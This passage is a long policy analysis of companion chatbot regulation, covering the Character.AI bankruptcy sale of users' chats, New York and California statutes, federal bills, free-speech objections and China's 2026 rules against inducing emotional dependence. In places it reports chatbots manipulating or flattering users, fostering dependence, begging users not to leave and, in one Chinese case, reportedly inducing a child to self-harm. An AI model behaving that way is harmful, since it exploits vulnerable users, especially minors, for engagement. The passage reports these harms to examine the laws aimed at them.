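The sale also made users' conversations an asset. The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character Technologies selected it on 14 November. It offered $10 million in cash, and the company asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The states had already set out nine conditions for handling users' data, but a draft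 sale contract contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

On 23 November a bipartisan coalition of 42 attorneys general filed an objection to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered by minors. Users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. Each chat came with the user's profile, internet address and, for some users, the company's risk score. The buyer would not have had to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

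The attorneys general made a straightforward argument that the sale would be deceptive, since the privacy policy had told users that the company did not sell personal information for money. They also cited the federal law that requires companies to get a parent's permission before sharing the data of a child under 13. They asked the court to reject the terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale, though Texas did not join them.

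Smirks and Pangs improved its earlier offer and won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Cash made up $24.7 million of the winning bid. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, but it will receive adults' chats so that those users can continue their conversations. As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved either sale and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

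The exclusion of minors is a real gain and was probably a response to pressure from the states, but it may miss children who gave a false age. The attorneys general had also asked for protection of chats that users wrote as minors, and the company's announcement does not make clear what happens to those chats if the user has since turned 18. Adults got much less protection. Character Technologies said the buyer was committed to high privacy standards, but that commitment protects them little unless the court makes it binding.

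### What liability can and cannot reach

General law adapted quickly. Garcia could sue over a type of product that barely existed three years earlier without waiting for a legislature to act. Lawsuits also allow lawyers to demand internal documents, which can reveal what a company knew about its design. The suits seem to have changed the product too. When Character Technologies announced its limit on minors in October 2025, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The suits were probably only part of the reason, because the FTC had sent its orders the month before and California had just passed its companion statute.

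Regulating through lawsuits is slow. Twenty-one months passed between Setzer's death and the date the new limit took effect. The settlements then left other companies without a clear rule about what a companion chatbot may do. A company with OpenAI's resources has reason to fear a large verdict, but a start-up with few assets can take the risk and go bankrupt if it loses.

The hardest case is an adult who depends on a companion chatbot but has had no crisis. Suppose a man of 40 has stopped seeing his friends and spends his evenings with a persona he knows is artificial. Nobody lied to him, he has no diagnosis, and he willingly pays a modest subscription. He would struggle to prove an injury, and he may not want to sue. An attorney general could act without him, but would need to argue that the design itself is unfair, and a judge might well see his use as an adult's free choice. California's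 private right of action makes it easier to sue over duties listed in the statute, but this helps him only if one of those duties covers his situation.

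## United States statutes: disclosure, crisis protocols and limits for minors

State legislatures have begun to pass laws specifically for companion chatbots. Under these laws, a provider can break the law by leaving out a required notice or safeguard, even if it deceived nobody. New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. Both mainly require providers to tell users that the chatbot is artificial and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. The laws that states passed in 2026 also restrict how a chatbot may behave towards a child. Few companion personas could comply with New York's newest law without a redesign.

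### New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243

The two laws define a companion chatbot differently. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers only systems that are designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship and that remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that never asks such questions seems to fall outside the law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has a looser definition. It covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across conversations, whatever its maker designed it for.

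New York's duties appear in New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025), and its penalties in New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025). They compare with California's as follows:

| | New York, 2025 law | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | To every user at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | To users if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human |
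| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a referral to a crisis service | Measures to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and a referral; the provider must publish details and, from July 2027, report its referrals every year |
| Extra duties to minors | None | For users the provider knows are minors: a notice that they are talking to AI, a break reminder every three hours, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against urging sexual conduct |
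| Money at stake | Civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
| Who may sue | The attorney general | Anyone whom a violation injures |

A provider that ignored New York's law for a year would risk about $5.5 million in penalties. Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* notes that the law does not explicitly let individuals sue. California's law does, which drew attention because the damages could accumulate, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

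Neither law restricts expressions of affection, so a persona may tell an adult that it loves him and dreads his leaving, as long as the required notices appear. New York's three-hour reminder applies only to a continuing conversation, so a user who opens the app fifteen times a day for twenty minutes may see only one notice a day. California's rule requires even less for adults, because a provider whose chatbot is plainly artificial may never have to notify them. Neither law would do much for an adult who depends on a companion chatbot but is not suicidal.

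SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that TechNet, an industry group, thought SB 243 would stifle innovation, while Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California opposed its "industry-friendly exemptions". The statute does not require age verification, although the same article said it did. Its protections for minors apply only when the provider knows that a user is a minor, which gives providers some reason to avoid learning users' ages.

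California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same month. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. In a message on the bill, his office cited the crisis protocols in SB 243 as the state's response to dangerous conversations.

### How the 2026 laws moved towards relational rules

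Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were in force by that date. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws kept the notice and the crisis protocol. Ten, including Washington's and Oregon's, added duties towards minors, while New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's did not. Providers generally have to take reasonable measures to block sexual content, avoid maximising engagement (for example, with points or rewards), and prevent emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. The duties on engagement and manipulation are relational rules, which SB 243 did not have.

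A rule about how a chatbot relates to users is easier to enforce when it names particular tactics. A tester can pose as a 13-year-old and check whether the chatbot offers a reward for returning or advises against talking to a parent, but there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot causes emotional dependence. However, a provider can drop every listed tactic and keep a warm, attentive persona that children still find hard to leave.

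Washington and Oregon also strengthened the older duties. In Washington, providers must prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to any user that it is human, while several other states require this only for minors. Oregon requires providers to plan a further intervention, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This goes beyond New York's 2025 law, under which a chatbot could show the same hotline number each time.

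Connecticut's law is closer to the bill that Newsom vetoed. It prohibits offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" any of a long list of harmful interactions. A persistent user can get almost any language model to produce almost anything, so the law's reach will depend largely on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable".

The newer laws also differ on which chatbots they cover. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with some exceptions for business and other narrow uses. This appears to include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether or not people use them for companionship.

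### New York's ban on unsafe features

Governor Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Press accounts describe it in two ways, and LaCasse used both: a law "banning companion chatbots for children" that engage in twelve prohibited categories of behavior, and a ban on unsafe features.

The statute bans features. According to New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a provider may not give a minor a chatbot with design features that lead it to:

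1. suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
3. offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them;
4. flatter the user or behave sycophantically;
5. bring up the user's emotions unprompted;
6. use health details or personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session;
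7. deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature;
8. simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help from professionals and suitable adults;
11. put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails;
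12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

Most of the first eight concern the features that define a persona. The first seems to rule out role-play with any human character, even one the child chose and knows is fictional. A chatbot that plays Juliet for an English assignment could violate it. The second could affect a chatbot that introduces itself as the student's tutor.

For companion chatbots in the narrow sense, New York's ban on features for minors is close to a ban on the product. The state's 2025 law defines an AI companion partly by its unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and the 2026 law prohibits those questions to minors. A chatbot that meets the state's definition therefore cannot lawfully serve a 15-year-old in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, pointed out this overlap, according to *New York Told Chatbots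 to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). A chatbot without the twelve prohibited features remains legal for minors, but it would resemble a reference tool more than a friend.

The law also covers general-purpose chatbots, because it applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. Chatbots for customer service, research or technical assistance are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. It was unclear whether the 2025 law covered ChatGPT, but S9051B almost certainly does, because ChatGPT will discuss personal topics such as a break-up as well as technical ones.

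The law also affects adults, because a provider may offer the twelve features only to users it has verified are adults. A user's own statement about age counts only if the user claims to be a minor. Providers must therefore give the version for minors to any adult in New York who declines the check.

The limit on memory has a serious flaw, which is that the text has no exception for safety. In an example Brinsa repeats from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it, and the chatbot may be unable to use the earlier conversation to warn her. A more worrying case is a teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks on Tuesday how many tablets are in a packet. The rule addresses a real problem, since a persona that recalls a child's confidences can seem like someone who cares, but an exception for emergencies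 would have done little to weaken it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The court can also order the company to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on them. The statute does not specify whether each message counts as a violation. It has no exception for providers that took reasonable precautions, and the features are unlawful if they produce the behaviour "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum found it uncertain whether one unexpected reply could make a company liable. Language models vary their output, so testing cannot guarantee that a chatbot will never give a reply that might break the law, such as telling a child that her poem is brilliant.

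The attorney general has an unusually large role. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, describes the bill as written in partnership with Attorney General Letitia James. Her office can now add features to the list and sue over them. In practice, it will probably decide through guidance and its choice of cases whether a reply such as "I'm proud of you for telling me that" counts as encouragement or flattery.

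Business groups thought the state should have waited. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the 2025 law had been in force for less than six months and that the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce it. That is a fair point about the crisis protocol, whose effects nobody had measured, but a weaker one about relationships, because on those the 2025 law had only a notice to test.

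### California's SB 1119

Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). It regulates much of the same conduct as New York's new law but gives providers more leeway. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a provider that allows children to use its chatbot must take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen behaviours. These include expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The law covers praise only when it is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", so a compliment on a poem is probably allowed.

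Unless a parent changes the settings, the law also requires a child's chatbot to have long-term memory and push notifications switched off, and limits the child to one hour of chat at a stretch and two hours a day. The memory rules are somewhat looser for users aged 16 and over. The definition of memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety, so a chatbot in California could still warn a child with a peanut allergy about peanuts.

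The statute requires providers to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. GovBuddy's summary incorrectly describes this as an annual duty. Independent audits begin by 2029 and recur every two years, but companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialist companion companies, including those with the most intimate products.

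Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Under SB 243, anyone injured could recover at least $1,000 per violation, so California has given minors many more rights but made it harder for them to collect damages.

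SB 1119 also appears to leave a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and most of their replacements don't start until 1 July 2027. The deletion has no start date of its own, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January. The crisis protocol, which protects users of all ages, stays in place throughout.

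### The GUARD Act and federal attempts to override the states

Congress does not appear to have passed a companion chatbot law as of December 2026. The best-known bill, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Tech Oversight (2026) reported that the mothers of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer attended. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill.

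Rival bills have followed. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which focuses on safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported that a July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit romantic interactions with children and require safeguards for parents. A Senate committee then advanced four child-safety proposals, some on chatbots, which conflict with a package the House has already passed. Several senators called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

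Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the administration can challenge one in court or press Congress to act. The order told officials to leave child-safety laws out of the pre-emption they were to propose, which probably protects much of what states have written about minors. It protects rules for adults, such as New York's three-hour notice, less. States have continued to regulate AI. In an October 2026 article about Hochul signing S9051B, Levy reported that Trump had warned states not to do so.

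### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict lawful speech based on its content, and several of the new rules do that. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague language of S9051B raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026), a submission from a technology trade association, argues that the law's subjective definitions would discourage companies from offering young people useful AI. Sepe would apply the law only to children under 13, so that teenagers keep their access to information. The concern about vague language is reasonable, because a company that cannot tell where encouragement becomes flattery, and faces a $25,000 penalty for a mistake, will probably make its chatbot curt with everyone under 18 or block them.

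The objectors can cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that minors have free-speech rights, and it gave little weight to studies that found a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not show causation. Research on companion chatbots currently has the same weakness. Age checks raise another problem, because adults would have to prove their age before a chatbot could offer them an opinion.

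Defenders of the laws can reply that a chatbot has no opinions or feelings to express, and that the state is regulating the design of a product. Judge Conway accepted part of that reasoning in the Garcia lawsuit. But video games are also products, and the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects them.

The reply is more convincing for some duties than for others. Courts allow states to require plain factual disclosures in commerce, and "this is not a human" is clearly one. Rules on sexual material gained support in 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. A ban on a chatbot telling a child to buy something to save the relationship resembles ordinary regulation of sales tactics. New York's categories on opinions and flattery look the most vulnerable, since they cover harmless remarks as well as manipulative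 ones. If a court struck those down, the law's severability clause could keep the rest of S9051B in force.

Civil-liberties and privacy groups have a similar complaint about the GUARD Act, that its language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The act's ban would be harder to defend than a list of prohibited tactics because it would also remove conversations that help lonely teenagers.

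### The objection to a patchwork of state rules

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. Ambrose (2026), who writes for a technology-policy think tank, warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that these bills may create a patchwork of laws that complicates compliance but does little to protect children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms to age verification and blanket bans.

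The problem seems manageable for the older duties, which are a notice and a crisis protocol. All twelve laws in the survey by Tobey and colleagues require both, and a provider can usually comply by following the strictest version everywhere. Supporters of state action can also point out that Congress has not supplied an alternative. Even the GUARD Act would let states enact their own protections, according to Tech Oversight, so passing it would not produce a single national rule.

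The objection is much stronger for relational rules, where meeting the strictest state's rule can make it harder to comply with another state's. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require procedures for escalating the response to users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. The chatbot, or the software around it, can recognise that a 16-year-old has raised suicide three times in a week only by using what she said in earlier sessions. New York's law appears to prohibit using minors' earlier sessions in this way. The provider could run different memory settings in different states, but it would then have to establish each user's location as well as age, and decide what happens to the chatbot's memory when a minor from another state visits New York.

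## China's national rule against designing for emotional dependence

China has one national rule on companion chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (the Measures). Its central provision bans providers from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

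Chinese authorities had already summoned the operator of a chat app called Zhumengdao in June 2025, after the app reportedly induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist, according to Dong and Wang's *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement* (2026). Earlier Chinese rules dealt first with data and algorithms and then with content. In a *Legal Daily* essay, Chen Zihan (2026) describes the Measures as a third stage, which governs the relationship between people and machines.

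### Which services the rule covers

The Measures apply to AI services that simulate a human's personality, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public in China "sustained emotional interaction". Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, considers "sustained" the decisive word. The rule mainly targets long-term companionship and does not cover a single exchange with a customer-service bot.

Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the Measures (2026). A product sold as a homework helper could therefore lose its exemption if a student confides in it every night, and so could a general-purpose chatbot such as Doubao.

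Dong and Wang object that "emotional interaction" is too vague to enforce. They suggest four signs of it: the exchange continues over many turns, the replies draw on the user's history, the conversation goes beyond the task into comfort or companionship, and the service exists mainly to build a relationship. They also point out that the final text dropped the draft's definition of a provider. This leaves it unclear how far a company that only supplies the underlying model shares the duties of the company that runs the app.

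Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures bind foreign providers. Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), thinks they probably do not, because China's earlier regulation on generative AI expressly covered foreign providers and the Measures do not mention them. Jia and Long (2026), in a commentary on the draft, think nearly identical wording could cover services supplied from abroad. The accounting firm PwC also thinks multinationals that supply apps or cloud services to the Chinese market may have to comply, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media. The broader reading fits the text better, since article 2 refers to the users' location, not the provider's. But the omission of foreign providers counts against it, and no reported case has addressed the question.

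The rule does not protect users outside China. The draft did not cover products aimed at them, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, and the final text is also limited to the public within China. A Chinese company can therefore run a separate overseas app with different characters.

### The ban on inducing dependence

Article 8 prohibits excessively catering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction in ways that harm their real relationships. It also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Han Kun thinks this second rule covers improper sales tactics and investment advice, so it would probably apply to a persona that asks the user to buy an upgrade to save their romance.

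The first rule can be read in two ways. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats damage to real relationships as one of several alternative harms. Latham & Watkins joins the elements with "and", which suggests that a regulator must show all of them. The Chinese sentence, as given in Guo (2026), a report on the rule taking effect, lists catering and dependence together and ends with the damage, so the second, narrower reading seems somewhat more natural. But that reading would make the rule harder to apply to a user who had no friends before he started using the chatbot, because he would have few real relationships for it to damage, even though he may be the user who most needs protection.

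Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Providers must also be able to warn of excessive dependence and guide users on emotional boundaries. Of the rules discussed so far, Article 10 comes closest to addressing the commercial decision behind a companion chatbot, but it is easy to avoid on paper. Companies set targets for the share of users who return each day rather than stating addiction as a goal, and the Measures do not say when such a target becomes unlawful.

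Engineers need to know what to test. Ma Yufei (2026), in a *Legal Daily* article on technical standards for these services, argues that reviewing single replies will miss the problem, because a chatbot's effect on users depends on the strength, frequency and timing of its emotional responses, and on its persistent personality and memory. Ma wants technical standards that make the legal duties measurable. This still had to be done in late November 2026, four months after the rule took effect. Guo reported in July that Fan Kefeng, deputy head of China's electronics standardisation institute, had also called for supporting standards.

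### Reminders and leaving

Providers must tell every user that the service is AI and not a person. If a provider notices that a user is becoming too dependent, it must repeat this prominently, for instance in a pop-up window, though the reminder is a weak remedy for users who already know.

The two-hour reminder applies to all users, although published summaries disagree on this. Just Security describes it as a reminder for everyone, while Latham & Watkins lists it among the duties that arise only when a user shows signs of dependence. The Chinese wording supports Just Security. As given in the *People's Daily* Overseas Edition, it requires providers to remind users to watch their time whenever their continuous use passes another two hours, and does not mention dependence. City-Yuwa's translation of article 18 also puts the reminder in a separate sentence, after the one about dependent users.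 Like New York's three-hour notice, the reminder depends on continuous use.

The rule on exit is more useful. Article 19 lets a user leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and the provider must then stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to hold the user back. A persona that begs an adult not to log off would break this rule, though it could have complied with all of Italy's conditions for Replika and both of the older American statutes. The article does not clearly cover a message the next morning saying how much the persona missed the user. To act against that message, a regulator would have to treat it as induced dependence under article 8.

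### Limits for minors

No provider may offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or a similar "virtual intimate relationship". Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use any other service the rule covers.

Providers must also build a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. The mode must let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors and, when they find one, switch the account to this mode or take other prescribed steps. They must also let users appeal, which matters for adults misidentified as minors.

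New York's new law lists twelve features that a minor's chatbot may not have, including most uses of memory, while China bans types of relationship. A 15-year-old in Shanghai may use a chatbot that remembers her exam and asks how she feels, as long as it doesn't act as her boyfriend or brother. It is less clear whether she may have a virtual best friend, because the Measures mention partners and relatives only as examples of banned relationships.

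A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 pupils in seven provinces found that nearly half turned to AI when something troubled them, the *People's Daily* Overseas Edition reported. More than a fifth said that at such times they wanted to talk only to AI, according to *Zhejiang Daily*. The newspaper also cited a hospital team's survey of over 40,000 pupils in Wenzhou, in which about 13% had problems in daily life from overusing AI. These figures show that many children confide in chatbots, but they do not establish that virtual partners do more harm than other personas, which the ban assumes. *Strictly prohibit virtual intimate relationship services for minors*, a *People's Daily* commentary carried by Huanqiu, gives the official case for the ban, which is that partners who grant every wish keep children in a comfort zone and leave them unprepared for emotional setbacks.

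### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026, according to its consultation notice (2025). The final text is looser than the draft in several places and stricter in a few.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
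| Suicidal users | A human operator takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and gives help; no human takeover |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship; guardians may have chats deleted | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services only under 14; no deletion right for guardians |
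| Training on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| After two hours | Prompt to pause | Prompt to watch the time |
| Fines | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The most serious change is that the final text drops the draft's requirement for a person to take over once a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Under article 13 of the final text, a provider that notices extreme emotions must generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in mortal danger or facing a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC may have thought human takeover unworkable for services with hundreds of millions of users, since it would need trained staff at all hours. But the change leaves much of the response to the same software the user was confiding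 in.

The duty to alert someone goes further than the American statutes, which mostly require a referral to a crisis service. An alert could save a life, but it could also reach a person the user fears, or the prospect of one could lead users to hide their feelings. The Measures make the duty conditional on protecting privacy but do not specify how a provider should balance privacy against the need to alert someone.

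The draft would also have barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives. This would have made it harder for fraudsters to pose as grandchildren, but it would also have prevented a widow from talking to a persona of her late husband. The final text drops the ban and encourages companionship for older people. According to Just Security, China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half of its older people live without their children. The change respects their right to choose, but warnings and guidance offer little protection to someone whose memory is failing. Dong and Wang similarly criticize the Measures for sorting users by age alone, with no special protection for adults with mental illness or intellectual disabilities. They propose a risk assessment before a user starts on the most immersive features, much as banks check whether an investment suits a customer.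 People would then have to answer questions about their mental health before they can use these features. The article proposes rules on consent, appeals and use of the data to limit this intrusion.

In a partial concession to the industry, the final text requires separate consent for training on users' chats only when the chats count as sensitive personal information. Geopolitechs had warned that requiring it for all chats would make such data almost impossible to get. A conversation about depression probably counts as sensitive and one about a dull day at work probably does not, so a provider has to tell them apart in the same chat log. Chinese providers had generally trained on chats unless the user opted out, and Han Kun expects that they will still have to change their opt-out systems. Users can also copy or delete their chat history.

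Guardians' right to have records deleted was also dropped. To illustrate that right, Geopolitechs had imagined a 16-year-old whose only outlet for years was a virtual companion, until a parent emailed the company to have the whole record erased.

### Safety assessments and penalties

China requires a safety assessment when a provider launches a companion service or adds related features, whereas American laws are mostly enforced after something has gone wrong. The provider must do another assessment if new technology significantly changes the service, if the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or if there is a risk to national security or the public interest. The provider sends its report to the provincial branch of the internet regulator, which reviews reports every year, can order a new assessment and can inspect the company on site. App stores must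 check these filings, and providers must separately register their algorithms.

The assessment covers safety measures, training data, responses to users in crisis, the number and ages of users, time spent on the service, protections for minors and older people, complaints, and fixes for known problems. Just Security notes that emotional dependence is not a separate item. A regulator could infer something about it from usage times, but a company can fill in the whole report without measuring dependence, which the rule was written to prevent.

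The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue a warning or public criticism, order the provider to fix the problem, and have it suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order the service to stop and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If the violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000). Fines under New York's 2025 law could reach $30,000 in two days. China's fines are probably low because this is a ministry rule, and Chinese ministries can set only modest fines without a statute behind them.

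The fine hardly matters to a large company. ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and an order to stop the service would cost the company far more than the fine. Breaches of other laws, such as the one on personal information, carry separate penalties. An order to stop may matter less to a tiny start-up, which can close one app and launch another.

### Political content

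The first item in article 8 bans companions from generating content that endangers national security or honour, incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, or undermines national unity. It also bans "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own, and anything contrary to "core socialist values", along with illegal religious activity, rumours, pornography and incitement to crime. Training data must also conform to core socialist values.

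These bans apply beyond companions. Han Kun treats them as the general prohibitions on illegal and harmful content, to which the Measures add new limits on emotional influence. The new limits protect users from manipulation by companies. But with companions, the bans also restrict private conversation, because people tell a companion things they would not post in public. A user who wants to talk about a relative's arrest or a banned religious group may find that the companion changes the subject, though it will discuss other topics.

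The political duties also affect how the rest of the rule should be judged, because the same system of supervision enforces both. Providers have to monitor users' emotional state to spot dependence or despair, and users have to register and give their age and a contact. In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, Xin (2026) compares the draft with the laws of New York and California and sees a difference of principle. The American laws leave the relationship to individual choice except in a crisis, while China's approach protects social relationships and values. Another government could copy the ban on induced dependence without the political duties, because the ban doesn't depend on them.

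### The persona closures of July 2026

The largest companies responded by removing their riskiest feature, user-built personas. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its personas on 30 June. In early July, Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would close theirs on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. *Science and Technology Daily* reported that Doubao's notice mentioned only a change in product functions. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told the newspaper that the closures were closely connected with long-term memory and assigned roles, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person.

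Users had about ten days' notice. According to Just Security, some users on the social platform Rednote mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives or partners and trained over years to speak like them. Others were angry at losing a chatbot they had come to see as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents of small children were relieved.

The Measures did not call for any of this. They require advance notice when a service ends but set no minimum period, and they do not prohibit custom personas for adults. Doubao and Qwen also seem to have removed more than the rule covers, because they closed the whole feature, including personas such as grammar tutors that involve no emotional relationship. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government-affiliated institute, told *Science and Technology Daily* that the rule was a guardrail for user-built personas and not a brake,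 but people who used them on Doubao lost access to them.

ByteDance directed Doubao users to its companion app, Maoxiang. This was a rational way to limit its risk, because it moved the regulated activity out of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. But it sent people who had grown attached to a persona to an app designed to encourage attachment. Chinese media reported that Maoxiang had its own review and anti-addiction systems.

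Maoxiang's minor mode is very strict. It offers only four personas, all for schoolwork (general homework, physics, English and classical Chinese), according to a *Beijing Daily* investigation cited by Just Security. But children may not end up in it. The app's privacy policy of 15 July says only that it "may" require age verification, and largely leaves the choice of minor mode to the user or a guardian. A child can also register with an adult's identity number or phone.

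EVE and MoMood went further in checking identity. The *People's Daily* Overseas Edition found that they now require users who say they are adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some apps lock minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In mid-July, the news outlet Jiemian found that most AI toys sold for children did not yet meet the Measures.

### Whether the rule protects all ages

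Just Security argues that the United States should learn from China and treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages. The Measures fill a gap in the Italian orders and American statutes by covering adults who depend on a persona but have had no crisis. A regulator can enforce the rule without waiting for a user to sue.

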